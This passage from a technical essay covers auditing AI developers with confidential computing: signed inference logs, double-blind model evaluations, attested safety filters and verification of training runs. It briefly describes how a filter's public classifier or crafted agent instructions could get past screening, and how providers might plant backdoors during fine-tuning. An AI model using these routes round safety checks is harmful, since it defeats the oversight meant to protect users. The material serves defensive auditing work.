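The Ritual engineer worries more about legal compulsion than burglary. A US national security letter demands records and forbids the provider to tell the customer, and the government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer suggests that the government might also demand a chip vendor's keys this way, but calls this speculative and cites no case. A reader of the essay objected that its advice amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that the providers' custody of the machines does protect against physical attacks, but conceded that it doesn't protect against legal demands.

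According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled which operators could join or added such controls afterwards, rather than staying open to anyone with a valid report.

For the developer in the example, a large provider's guards are a reasonable defence if the key server accepts only that provider's machines. In an audit, the same guards work for the adversary, so nobody on the site has a reason to report the theft. Gloria Z is therefore right to treat physical attacks as in scope for a treaty.

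An auditor in that position needs its own people and seals at the machines before the first log entry. Even then, a key that the firm extracted before the inspectors arrived would sign valid reports. The inspectors should therefore watch the firm reset each Intel CPU, then record the CPU's new identity themselves. A reset cannot replace the GPUs' fused keys, so for those chips the auditor has to trust everyone who had them between the factory and the inspection.

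## Recording inference and evaluations for an outside auditor

An auditor who has reason to trust the chips still needs a record of what the developer did with them. In the example job, the attestation identifies the program and the eight GPUs at start-up, but does not cover the requests the program served over the following month. The program therefore has to keep a log that the auditor can check without reading customers' prompts or receiving the 140 GB of weights.

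### Three tests of a log

Gloria Z proposes that AI companies declare their workloads, much as states declare their nuclear facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An auditor would then apply three tests to the declarations.

| Test | Question in the example job | How far attestation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did the declared 70-billion-parameter model produce this answer, with the stated amount of compute? | Directly, because it identifies the program that wrote the entry |
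| Policy adherence | Had the auditor approved this model, and did the required safety filter run? | Directly, once somebody has reviewed the program |
| Completeness | Did the eight GPUs do any work that is missing from the log? | Little, because a report describes one VM and not its neighbours |

Attestation helps most with accuracy because the measured program, rather than the developer, writes the entries about its own work. A manager who wants a false entry has to steal a signing key or change the program, which also changes the measurement.

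Gloria Z defines completeness as an upper bound on undeclared compute, whether on chips the auditor doesn't know about or on known GPUs. Establishing this bound requires evidence from outside the log, such as power readings.

### One entry, field by field

An entry for one request could contain the fields below. The sizes assume 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature.

| Field | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
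| Time | Clock reading, plus the latest random number from the auditor | 40 bytes |
| Weights | Hash of the numbers that the GPUs actually used | 32 bytes |
| Program | Hash of the software image and its settings | 32 bytes |
| Input | Salted hash of the prompt | 32 bytes |
| Output | Salted hash of the answer | 32 bytes |
| Compute | Tokens read and written | 8 bytes |
| Signature | Made with a key that the attestation names | 64 bytes |

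An entry takes up 240 bytes, so a million requests produce 240 MB of log.

The signature connects the entry to the hardware because the program places a hash of its public key in the CPU's attestation report, as the loader does when it requests the weight key. The auditor checks that report once and then checks only an ordinary signature for each entry. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that instead requests a fresh attestation for every reply, so each reply carries its own hardware evidence but requires its own hardware signature. In *OpenPcc*, a gateway caches attestation tokens for many requests, which reduces the overhead to a few milliseconds per request.

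The clock reading is weak evidence because a VM can get its time from the hypervisor, which an audited firm controls. The random number helps because, if the auditor issues a new one every hour, an entry containing the 2 p.m. number cannot have been written before 2 p.m.

The weights field is easy to get wrong. Gloria Z warns that a loose hashing scheme can give two very different models the same hash even if the hash function is secure. For example, if a program hashes the numbers without their layout, a matrix of 2 rows and 3 columns gets the same hash as one of 3 rows and 2 columns that has the same numbers in the same order. Hashing too early in the loading process is also a mistake. If the program hashes the 16-bit file and then rounds the numbers to 8 bits, the entry will contain the hash of a model that the GPUs never ran. The hash should also cover any adapter, because an adapter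 can change the model's behaviour without changing the main file.

### Hiding prompts that someone could guess

A hash cannot be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. If a prompt consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possible prompts, and a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds. Answers can be even easier to guess, because a model that replies only "yes" or "no" has just two possible answers.

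The program prevents this by adding a salt, a random value that it joins to the text before hashing. For a prompt x and a 32-byte salt s, the entry contains

H(s ‖ x).

Someone who guesses the prompt correctly still cannot confirm the guess without trying up to 2²⁵⁶ salts. Every field needs a fresh salt, because otherwise identical prompts produce identical hashes, and a reader of the log can count how often customers repeat a prompt.

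The program can return the salts to the customer with the answer. A customer with a complaint can then give the auditor the prompt, the answer and both salts, and the auditor recomputes the hashes and finds the matching entry. The developer cannot claim that the customer asked something else, because that would require a different prompt with the same hash. But if the program keeps no copy of the prompt, only the customer can open the entry. To open entries at random, the auditor needs the program to store encrypted prompts and salts, which weakens any promise to customers that the service retains nothing. The developer has to agree with the auditor on whether to store them before the program records its first entry.

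The time and compute entries in the log stay readable. If the log shows one request at 03:12 with 3,912 input tokens, anyone who watched a customer's encrypted connection at that time can link the request to the customer, and its length suggests the customer sent a document rather than a short question. The program could put the exact time and token count inside a salted hash and publish only hourly totals. At a million requests a day, each request would be one of about 42,000 in an average hour. But the auditor could no longer see a single unusually large request, and in an hour with only one customer, the total would be that customer's exact usage.

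Hardware performance counters would give the auditor a separate measurement of the compute used. Gloria Z points out that the CounterSEVeillance attacks extracted secrets from such counters, so counters that help the auditor may also leak secrets to an attacker.

### Proving one entry among a million

The firm may prefer to hold the log itself, since even hashed entries reveal traffic patterns. In that case the auditor needs a short value that commits the firm to the whole log, and the program can compute one with a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs up the results and repeats until one hash, the root, is left:

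leaf = H(0 ‖ entry), parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right).

The prefixes 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes inside the tree as an entry.

With eight entries, the tree has three levels above the leaves. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the firm supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root.

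Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of 2^k entries needs k hashes in the proof. For about a million entries,

2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and 20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

If the program chained the entries, with each hash covering the previous one, proving an average entry would take about half a million hashes, or 16 MB.

Altering an entry changes every hash on the path above it, so to keep the old root the firm would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can do for a sound hash function. The program can also chain the hourly roots as a measurement register does, by hashing the old value together with each new root. If the auditor receives the result every hour, the firm cannot drop or rewrite an earlier hour unnoticed. Together, the hourly value and the random number also place each entry between two moments that the auditor observed.

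The program must also write the entry before it releases the answer, or the host can cut the power in between and leave an answer without an entry. After a restart, it must get the last value from the auditor and not from the host's disk, where the host could have restored an older one. A firm with several auditors might show each a different log, but requiring it to publish the roots in a public log prevents this.

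### Evaluating a model without exchanging secrets

A safety evaluation adds a second secret. The developer will not hand over the weights, and the evaluator does not want to reveal test questions that the developer might train on, even by accident. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol in which each side sends its secret to a TEE and neither sees the other's:

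1. The auditor agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. A fresh TEE starts from a published image, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
3. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this TEE can decrypt it, and sends it.
4. The auditor makes the same check and sends the test code and questions under a separate key.
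5. The TEE runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the TEE.
6. The TEE publishes one overall score, with an attestation that links it to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Then it shuts down.

Releasing only a single score limits how much either side can leak. A score on 500 questions can take 501 values, so it carries at most about 9 bits. Test code would need more than a hundred billion runs to leak the example job's 140 GB through such scores. A result file containing free text could leak far more.

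The published pseudocode for step 6 lists the hashes of the model and the test material as the signed data but leaves out the score, although Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation covers it. An implementer should include the score, because otherwise the host could publish a different score with a valid signature. They also note that the protocol listings omit replay prevention and key rotation, which a real system needs.

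The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounded to 4 bits per parameter, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated VMs without storage or network access of their own. The team compared the enclave with ordinary machines on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies).

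| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

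With the same four cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than the ordinary machine. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because the team had to rent a machine twice the size. Schnabl and colleagues also report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio matches the ordinary four-core machine. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It would take 15 hours to generate 100,000 tokens, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU.

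The scores are good enough to show that the method works, though the rounded model did worse than the 16-bit one on MMLU and XSum. Part of the MMLU gap comes from replies that the test code could not parse, since accuracy rises to 57.4% when they are excluded. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% are 12 and 13 replies out of 500, too few to distinguish the two models.

The prototype does not settle how to evaluate a large model on GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold with protected GPUs. Later benchmarks of protected GPUs found throughput losses of about 1% to 39%, so that estimate now looks cautious. Schnabl and colleagues also cite the lack of multi-GPU support, which NVIDIA has since added. The prototype did not need to bind GPU reports to a CPU report, but the example job would need to do so for its eight H100s.

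Their rule for serving users would be harder to carry over. It gives each user session a fresh enclave with empty memory, so that nothing from one prompt survives into the next. In the example job, every session would have to load the 140 GB again, which would take about six seconds even over eight protected links at once. The GPUs also could no longer process many customers' requests in one batch.

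### Pilots with institutes and laboratories

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the open-source privacy software PySyft, tested a similar arrangement on GPUs in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the set-up, which used an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The open model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own model, and the test set had five rows, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

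In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced an evaluation in which both sides did. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on harmful content in Singapore's context. Each model run used a confidential VM on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and one H100.

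Code is harder to protect here than weights. Schnabl and colleagues hide only the weights and leave the model's code public, but a laboratory's inference code can also reveal trade secrets. With PySyft, each side uploads its code with the sensitive parts redacted, and the program runs only after both sides approve. A companion tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, such as additions and multiplications from a public library, and none that can use the network. Either side can first publish a mock model or mock questions so that the other can write code against them. The only extra power the party renting the machine has is to switch it off.

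Google did not meet this standard in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only public components was too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code that handled its questions. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds because the builds take private signing keys as an input. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

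OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind was unable to see the prompts and responses. Trask and colleagues base an enclave's privacy on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. In this pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the evidence, so a dishonest Google might not have needed a chip maker's help. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a curious employee could not see the prompts and responses than that the company as a whole could not.

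Trask and colleagues put the compute overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Their next step is to run evaluations across many servers, which the largest models need. NIST, the US standards agency, is also collaborating with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft, and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

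### Tying the served model to the evaluated one

An evaluation score is weak evidence about a service if the developer can evaluate one model and serve another. Schnabl and colleagues use hashes to detect such a swap. The serving TEE downloads the evaluation's attestation from the public log and includes it in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the TEE hashes it, compares the hash with the one in the evaluation record, and shuts down if they differ. With every answer, the customer receives an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the evaluation score. A customer who gets a harmful answer can use this attestation to show a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

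The auditor in the example job can do the same with the log by comparing the weights field of each entry with the hash in the evaluation record. Changing one parameter out of 70 billion gives a new hash, so a developer who makes even a harmless correction has to repeat the evaluation or persuade the auditor to accept the new hash.

Developers often quantize a model (round its weights to lower precision) after testing it. Schnabl and colleagues have a TEE quantize the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and quantized versions. The statement shows which model the quantized version came from, but not that the two behave the same, and the paper's MMLU results suggest that they may not. An auditor should therefore ask for an evaluation of the exact version that customers use.

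New sampling settings or a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, can change a model's answers without changing its weights. The program field in the example log therefore has to cover both. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure runs the model in an Intel TDX machine under a public attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt.

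### Proving that a safety filter ran

An auditor may require the developer to screen every prompt, for example for requests about weapons. With attestation, the auditor can check the program that every conversation must pass through, without invading customers' privacy by reading the conversations.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a public wrapper program contains a filter and its settings. The developer's private agent (a model with its instructions and tools) goes into the wrapper as a secret input, and every message to or from it passes through the wrapper, including any calls to outside tools. For each reply, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. The user compares the measurement with that of the public source code. If they match, the user can conclude that the filter ran on this exchange, without seeing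 the agent.

In the example job, the filter could work like this:

1. The program decrypts a prompt and gives it to a classifier, a small model that scores how dangerous the request is.
2. If the score is above a fixed limit, the program refuses. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to the main model and checks the answer in the same way.
3. The program writes an entry that includes the verdict, and then replies to the customer.

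The auditor reviews the source code once to confirm that every path to the main model goes through the classifier. After that, the auditor only needs to check the program's hash in each entry, provided that the hash also covers the classifier's weights and the limit. If the limit were an unmeasured setting, a developer could raise it to turn the filter off, and every entry would still look correct.

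The filter must also be running, not just present on the disk. Gloria Z makes this point about launch measurements in general and describes how Tinfoil handles it. Tinfoil's measurement covers a configuration file and a small boot program. The boot program runs first, enforces the configuration, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcome to the signed report.

Gloria Z suggests that the program send flagged conversations to a second private system, which handles them under its own attested policy. The same approach works for access rules. The program can require a signature from an authorisation service, or a cryptographic proof of age from an outside checker, without the developer or auditor learning which customer sent which prompt.

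This evidence concerns only whether the filter ran, and the filter can still miss a dangerous request. Its source code is public, so people who want to get past it can practise on their own copy. The developer can also get past it by writing agent instructions that produce harmful text in a form the classifier does not recognise. The auditor therefore has to test the classifier's quality separately, and could use the evaluation protocol above.

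### What providers offer in late 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. It rates attested inference "near-term", meaning the technology exists and providers could integrate it in two to three years. Ansari found attested inference in none of the main commercial model APIs.

| Provider | Attested hardware for rent | Attested inference through its model interface |
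|---|---|---|
| Google | Confidential VMs and Confidential Space | Not on Vertex AI |
| AWS | Nitro Enclaves | Not on Bedrock |
| Anthropic | None documented | None documented |
| OpenAI | None documented | None documented |

Ansari attributes the gap to the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. The findings rest on vendor documentation from 22 May 2026, so a developer should check the current pages before relying on them. The Gemini pilot came later, but it was a special arrangement with two evaluators that Google's customers cannot order.

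The survey also left out Azure because its OpenAI service largely repeats OpenAI's own. But Microsoft runs the confidential inference service with the published attestation policy on Azure, so the statement that major providers lack attested inference is too broad. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil also offer attested inference, and Cohere sells an encrypted inference service.

Ansari gives a lower rating to signed evidence for each answer, which the log in the example job needs, and places it in the "requires R&D" group, roughly five to ten years away, because no provider in the survey offers it. The nearest products are the signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning, which do not cover the prompt, the weights and the final answer together. Three of the surveyed providers produce evaluation reports, but none signs the results, so a customer has no signed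 score to compare with the served model.

An estimate of five to ten years seems long for the signature alone. Schnabl and colleagues' CPU prototype already signs each answer, and a developer who rents a confidential VM with an H100 can write a program that signs its own entries. Getting a large provider to do this for its commercial models, with code that outsiders may inspect, will probably take longer than the engineering. Ansari also rates the mechanisms less favourably when the provider is the adversary, and rates none of the twenty, including attested inference, as adequate when a state runs the service.

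## Recording a training run

The inference log shows which weights produced an answer but not how the developer trained them. An auditor needs a record of the training run to check rules about training, such as a cap on compute or a ban on certain data.

### Why training is harder to record than inference

An inference request takes seconds and leaves the weights unchanged, so each log entry is independent of the others. Each training step changes the weights that the next step starts from, so an undeclared step early in the run can affect everything after it.

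Large runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. When a machine fails, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and discard any later steps. They also fix bugs and change settings during the run, so several versions of the program may have produced one model.

The auditor can't simply repeat the run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) argues that the developer won't want to hand over its data and weights, that the repeat would need as much computing as the original, and that hardware noise would make the final weights slightly different.

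A record has to fix six things:

| Item | What the record holds | What a developer could hide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Their hash, or the random seed that generates them | Earlier, undeclared training |
| Data order | A hash of each batch, in sequence | Forbidden data, or data built to steer the weights |
| Code | A hash of the program, with a new entry for each change | A different training method |
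| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and random seeds | A lower learning rate that masks the effect of extra data |
| Checkpoints | Hashes of the saved states, at regular intervals | Steps that never ran, or ran differently |
| Compute | Chips and running time, including abandoned steps | Other work during the same period |

The hashes are tiny, but the checkpoints take up a lot of storage. AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps two extra numbers for each parameter. At 16 bits per number, the example job's model has 140 GB of weights and 280 GB of optimizer state, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 420 TB.

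The developer can record a training run by keeping the whole run inside protected machines that sign each checkpoint, or by training on ordinary machines and committing to hashes, some of which a trusted machine later checks.

### Signing checkpoints inside protected machines

A protected run could work like this:

1. A confidential VM and its GPUs pass attestation. The VM loads the initial weights and hashes them.
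2. The VM trains for a fixed number of steps, hashing each batch of data as it loads it.
3. It encrypts and saves a checkpoint, then signs a statement containing the hashes of the previous checkpoint, the data, the code, the settings and the new checkpoint, along with the chips and time used.
4. After a failure or a software update, a new VM passes attestation, checks the last statement and loads only the checkpoint that matches it.

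As with the inference log, the new VM should get the last statement from the auditor. Otherwise the host could start a second branch of training from an old checkpoint. This arrangement also works for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run, because the program can hash each batch before using it.

This is practical on current hardware for a run that fits on one server. A confidential VM can use up to eight NVIDIA GPUs and reduces training speed by roughly 10 to 30%. A run on 1,000 GPUs would need 125 such VMs, and each would have to attest to the others. Gradients exchanged between VMs would also have to pass through the CPUs, which would slow training further.

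*GPU Travelling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates on real hardware a way for several organisations, such as hospitals with patient records, to train one model without revealing their data to each other. Each organisation keeps its data in its own confidential VM. Another VM, the orchestrator, runs a training program that all the organisations have inspected. A single H100 moves between the VMs to collect data.

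An H100 normally wipes its memory when the host assigns it to another VM. Zhao and colleagues changed the open part of NVIDIA's driver and the host's Linux kernel so that the GPU keeps the model in memory. Before each move to a new data holder, the orchestrator erases the previous holder's data from the GPU. It then passes its session keys to the new holder's VM, and the hypervisor reroutes the PCIe connection. When the GPU returns, the orchestrator changes the keys so the data holder can no longer read its traffic.

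Each switch takes about 150 milliseconds. Loading 512 MiB of data this way took about one second, compared with 4.4 seconds over an encrypted network connection between VMs. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, loading fell from 7.3 seconds to one, while the computation took about 1,230 seconds either way. The gain is therefore small on a fast network, but sending the same data at 4 megabits per second took 1,116 seconds.

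The system does not sign checkpoints. A data holder can also read or change the model while holding the GPU, and a training record would have to close this gap. Zhao and colleagues treat such tampering as a separate problem because their goal is to protect the datasets. For an auditor, it means that the weights could change outside the inspected program. The orchestrator could detect this by hashing the weights before the GPU leaves and again when it returns.

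The prototype uses one GPU. If the orchestrator fails, the run stops. Moving live training to a replacement VM would require changes to NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, so Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work. A developer can instead restart from a saved checkpoint and lose only the steps since then.

### Committing first and checking later

Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips should hash the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and store the hashes. If the moments were predictable, a developer could swap in fake weights just before each one. The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector who reads a hash from a chip would ask the developer for the transcript that leads to those weights.

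The scheme relies on the training data and settings almost completely determining the weights. Shavit thinks it plausible, but does not prove, that a developer would find it very hard to invent another transcript ending in the same weights. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory and distinguish training from other work, such as climate simulation. The GPU attestation reports described earlier do neither, since they cover the GPU's firmware and settings.

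Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for a false transcript. They call the general problem "proof of training data". Their first defence makes the starting weights and data order depend on the data itself. For training items d_1 to d_n and a random number r that the developer picks, the seed is

s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_n) ‖ r).

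The seed depends on the training data and determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document changes both. A developer who trained on forbidden data can't afterwards swap in a permitted dataset, because it would require a different order. The developer also can't choose starting weights close to the finished model.

The most direct test is to replay a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. Let W_0 be the old checkpoint, W_1 the reported new one and W the one that the auditor gets by retraining from W_0. The error is

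‖W − W_1‖ / ½(‖W − W_0‖ + ‖W_1 − W_0‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. This compares the gap between the two results with the average distance that the weights moved. Hardware noise makes the gap nonzero, so the auditor has to set a tolerance.

Replay takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs much less. A model does unusually well on data it has just seen, and the effect fades later. For each segment, the auditor measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on 1% of the data and compares it with the loss on data held out of training. If the checkpoint came from that data, the advantage should jump at that point in the run. These tests use about 1.3% of the training compute.

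The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The tests caught transcripts that joined two separate runs, contained invented intermediate checkpoints or claimed data the model had not seen. The memorisation test could not detect extra data, because the auditor did not have that data to test. But adding 5% of computer code to one segment caused a visible jump in the weights, and a replay confirmed the mismatch.

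The tests miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and small edits to the weights that could plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). They also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute the seed from data that doesn't exist yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this limit as a research problem, along with the reverse task of proving that a developer did not use a particular dataset.

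### AFTUNE: replaying fine-tuning in a small TEE

AFTUNE, a system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe, moves the replay into a TEE. A client sends training data to a provider, which fine-tunes its own secret model on that data. The client wants to know that the provider did the agreed work, but may not see the weights. The system divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps:

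1. Before the job, the provider publishes a hash of its base model, and the client hashes the training data.
2. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs. At the edges of each block, it saves the numbers that pass between layers, the weights and the optimizer state. It sends the client their hashes.
3. After training, the client chooses blocks to check.
4. A CPU TEE on the provider's side loads the saved numbers for one block and compares them with the hashes. It then repeats the calculation, including the weight update, and tells the client whether the results match.

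Each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, so a provider that falsifies one block creates a mismatch either inside that block or between it and a neighbour. This chain of inputs ends at the base model's hash and the client's own data. The client should choose which blocks to check only after it has received all the hashes, because a provider that sees TEEs starting during training can learn which blocks the client tends to pick.

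The TEE had only 16 GB of memory, so it never held a whole large model. Jin and colleagues also tried training their smallest model, ViT-Large, entirely inside the TEE, which took 31 times as long as on the GPU.

| Model | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | TEE time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (language) | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 s |
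| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 25–83% | 10–35 GB | 9–74 s |
| ViT-Large (images) | 26–71% | 2–7 GB | 9–22 s |

Larger blocks cut the training overhead and storage but take longer to check. These figures come from training with a simple optimizer. Switching Llama to AdamW raised the overhead from 21% to 33% for one block size. Without recording, the two language models trained for only one to two minutes, so the results are weak evidence about a run that lasts weeks.

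Storage is the bigger obstacle to longer runs. The least demanding Llama setting stores about 64 MB per training example, so a job with 100,000 examples would need 6.4 TB. The TEE's memory would also limit the example job. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each layer has 1.75 GB of weights and 3.5 GB of AdamW state, so a 16 GB TEE could handle at most two or three layers at a time.

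Jin and colleagues calculated how likely a client is to catch each kind of cheating on Llama, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider does | Blocks the client checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
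| Replaces 10% of the data | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Alters 20% of the parameters at one step | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skipped work is easy to find because it affects many blocks. A provider that plants a backdoor may need to change only one or two, so even a client that checks half of the run misses some of these changes. When Jin and colleagues planted two known kinds of backdoor and checked the affected blocks, the results differed clearly from those of an honest run, so the weakness is in choosing the right blocks to check.

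Rounding errors did not hide tampering with the weights during training, because a successful attack changed the weights by far more than the errors did. Inference checks were less reliable because, with 16-bit arithmetic, an attacker could keep changes to the values passed between layers within the normal rounding error. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for recorded inference. The example job's 16-bit model would need to run at higher precision to use this check.

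An auditor can't adopt AFTUNE unchanged, because AFTUNE relies on the client to supply the data. In an audit, the firm supplies both the data and its hashes. The replay can show that the firm trained on the data it committed to, but the auditor still needs to check whether that data was allowed. A reviewed program in the TEE could search the data for forbidden material.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that uses a TEE throughout training to prove that the developer applied differential privacy. A CPU TEE holds the weights, optimizer state and random numbers, while an untrusted GPU computes the gradients. The TEE recomputes a random sample of the gradients.

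### What 20 replays can catch

Suppose the developer in the example trained its model on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days and committed to 1,000 checkpoints. Each checkpoint ends a segment of about 43 minutes. After the developer has submitted every hash, the auditor picks 20 segments at random and replays them. This takes 2% of the run's compute, or 14,400 GPU-hours.

If 50 of the 1,000 segments are false, each pick has a 95% chance of landing on an honest one. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

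1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The auditor never picks the same segment twice, which makes the true chance slightly higher.

| False segments | 20 replays (2% of the run) | 60 replays (6% of the run) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 95% |
| 200 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

A 64% risk of exposure would probably deter a company that depends on its reputation. It may not deter a state, which could also confine its forbidden training to five segments, reducing the risk to 10%. The auditor can raise the chance of exposure by first running the low-compute tests on every segment, then replaying the segments with unusual jumps in the weights.

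The calculation assumes that a replay always exposes a false segment, which requires a tolerance smaller than the differences the cheating causes. It also covers only the declared run, so a run that the developer hid would not appear among the 1,000 segments.

### What the auditor learns

Shavit aimed to let inspectors check a training run without making developers disclose their models or data. The later tests did not meet that goal. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor may see the data, weights and code, and they suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

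Even hashes reveal information through their timing. If hashes arrive every 43 minutes and then stop for six hours, the auditor can infer a failure or a pause. An auditor who knows the number of chips can also use the intervals to work out how much compute each segment took. To hide this, the developer could send a salted hash every hour whether or not it had a new checkpoint, but the auditor would then lose evidence about compute.

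Encryption doesn't hide a file's size, which can hint at the model's design. A 420 GB checkpoint suggests a 70-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW at 16 bits, and a sudden change in size suggests that the design changed. In a system like AFTUNE, the size of the values saved between layers also hints at the model's width, and the number of blocks hints at its depth. The developer can pad the files to a fixed size, or keep them private and show the auditor only their hashes.

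The data hashes in the seed formula also leak information, though less obviously. Like unsalted prompt hashes, they let anyone confirm a guess about the data, so a newspaper could learn whether the developer had trained on its articles. The developer can salt these hashes too, and reveal the data and salt behind selected ones to the auditor.

Replaying segments outside a TEE reveals by far the most to the auditor. Twenty segments contain 2% of the training data, and each replay also needs a full checkpoint. If the auditor picks the segments at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one comes from the last tenth of the run, in which case the auditor would receive a nearly finished model.

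If the replay runs inside a TEE, the auditor gets only the results. If each replay returns just a pass or a fail, 20 replays disclose at most 20 bits. A program that also reported the error for every layer would disclose more, so the developer should review what the replay program can output before giving it any checkpoint.

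## Finding false entries and missing work

Logs and signed checkpoints cover only the work that a protected machine reports about itself. An attestation describes one confidential VM, and the same host can run other VMs that appear in no report. At the scale of a data center, a small omission adds up quickly. Gloria Z imagines a site with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, where 1% of the capacity does undeclared work:

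10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second.

At that rate, the undeclared work reaches 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real programs would take somewhat longer because they rarely reach a chip's full speed. An auditor who wants to enforce such a threshold has to find false entries in the log and also limit how much work could be missing from it.

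### Recomputing entries at random

To find false entries, the auditor has a trusted machine repeat some of the logged work. If a fraction f of the entries is false and the auditor picks k entries at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the entries in a log are false, 300 checks find at least one of them about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the fraction of false entries but hardly at all on the length of the log, so 300 checks work as well for a million entries as for a hundred thousand. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence, and 300 checks would almost certainly miss a single false entry among a million.

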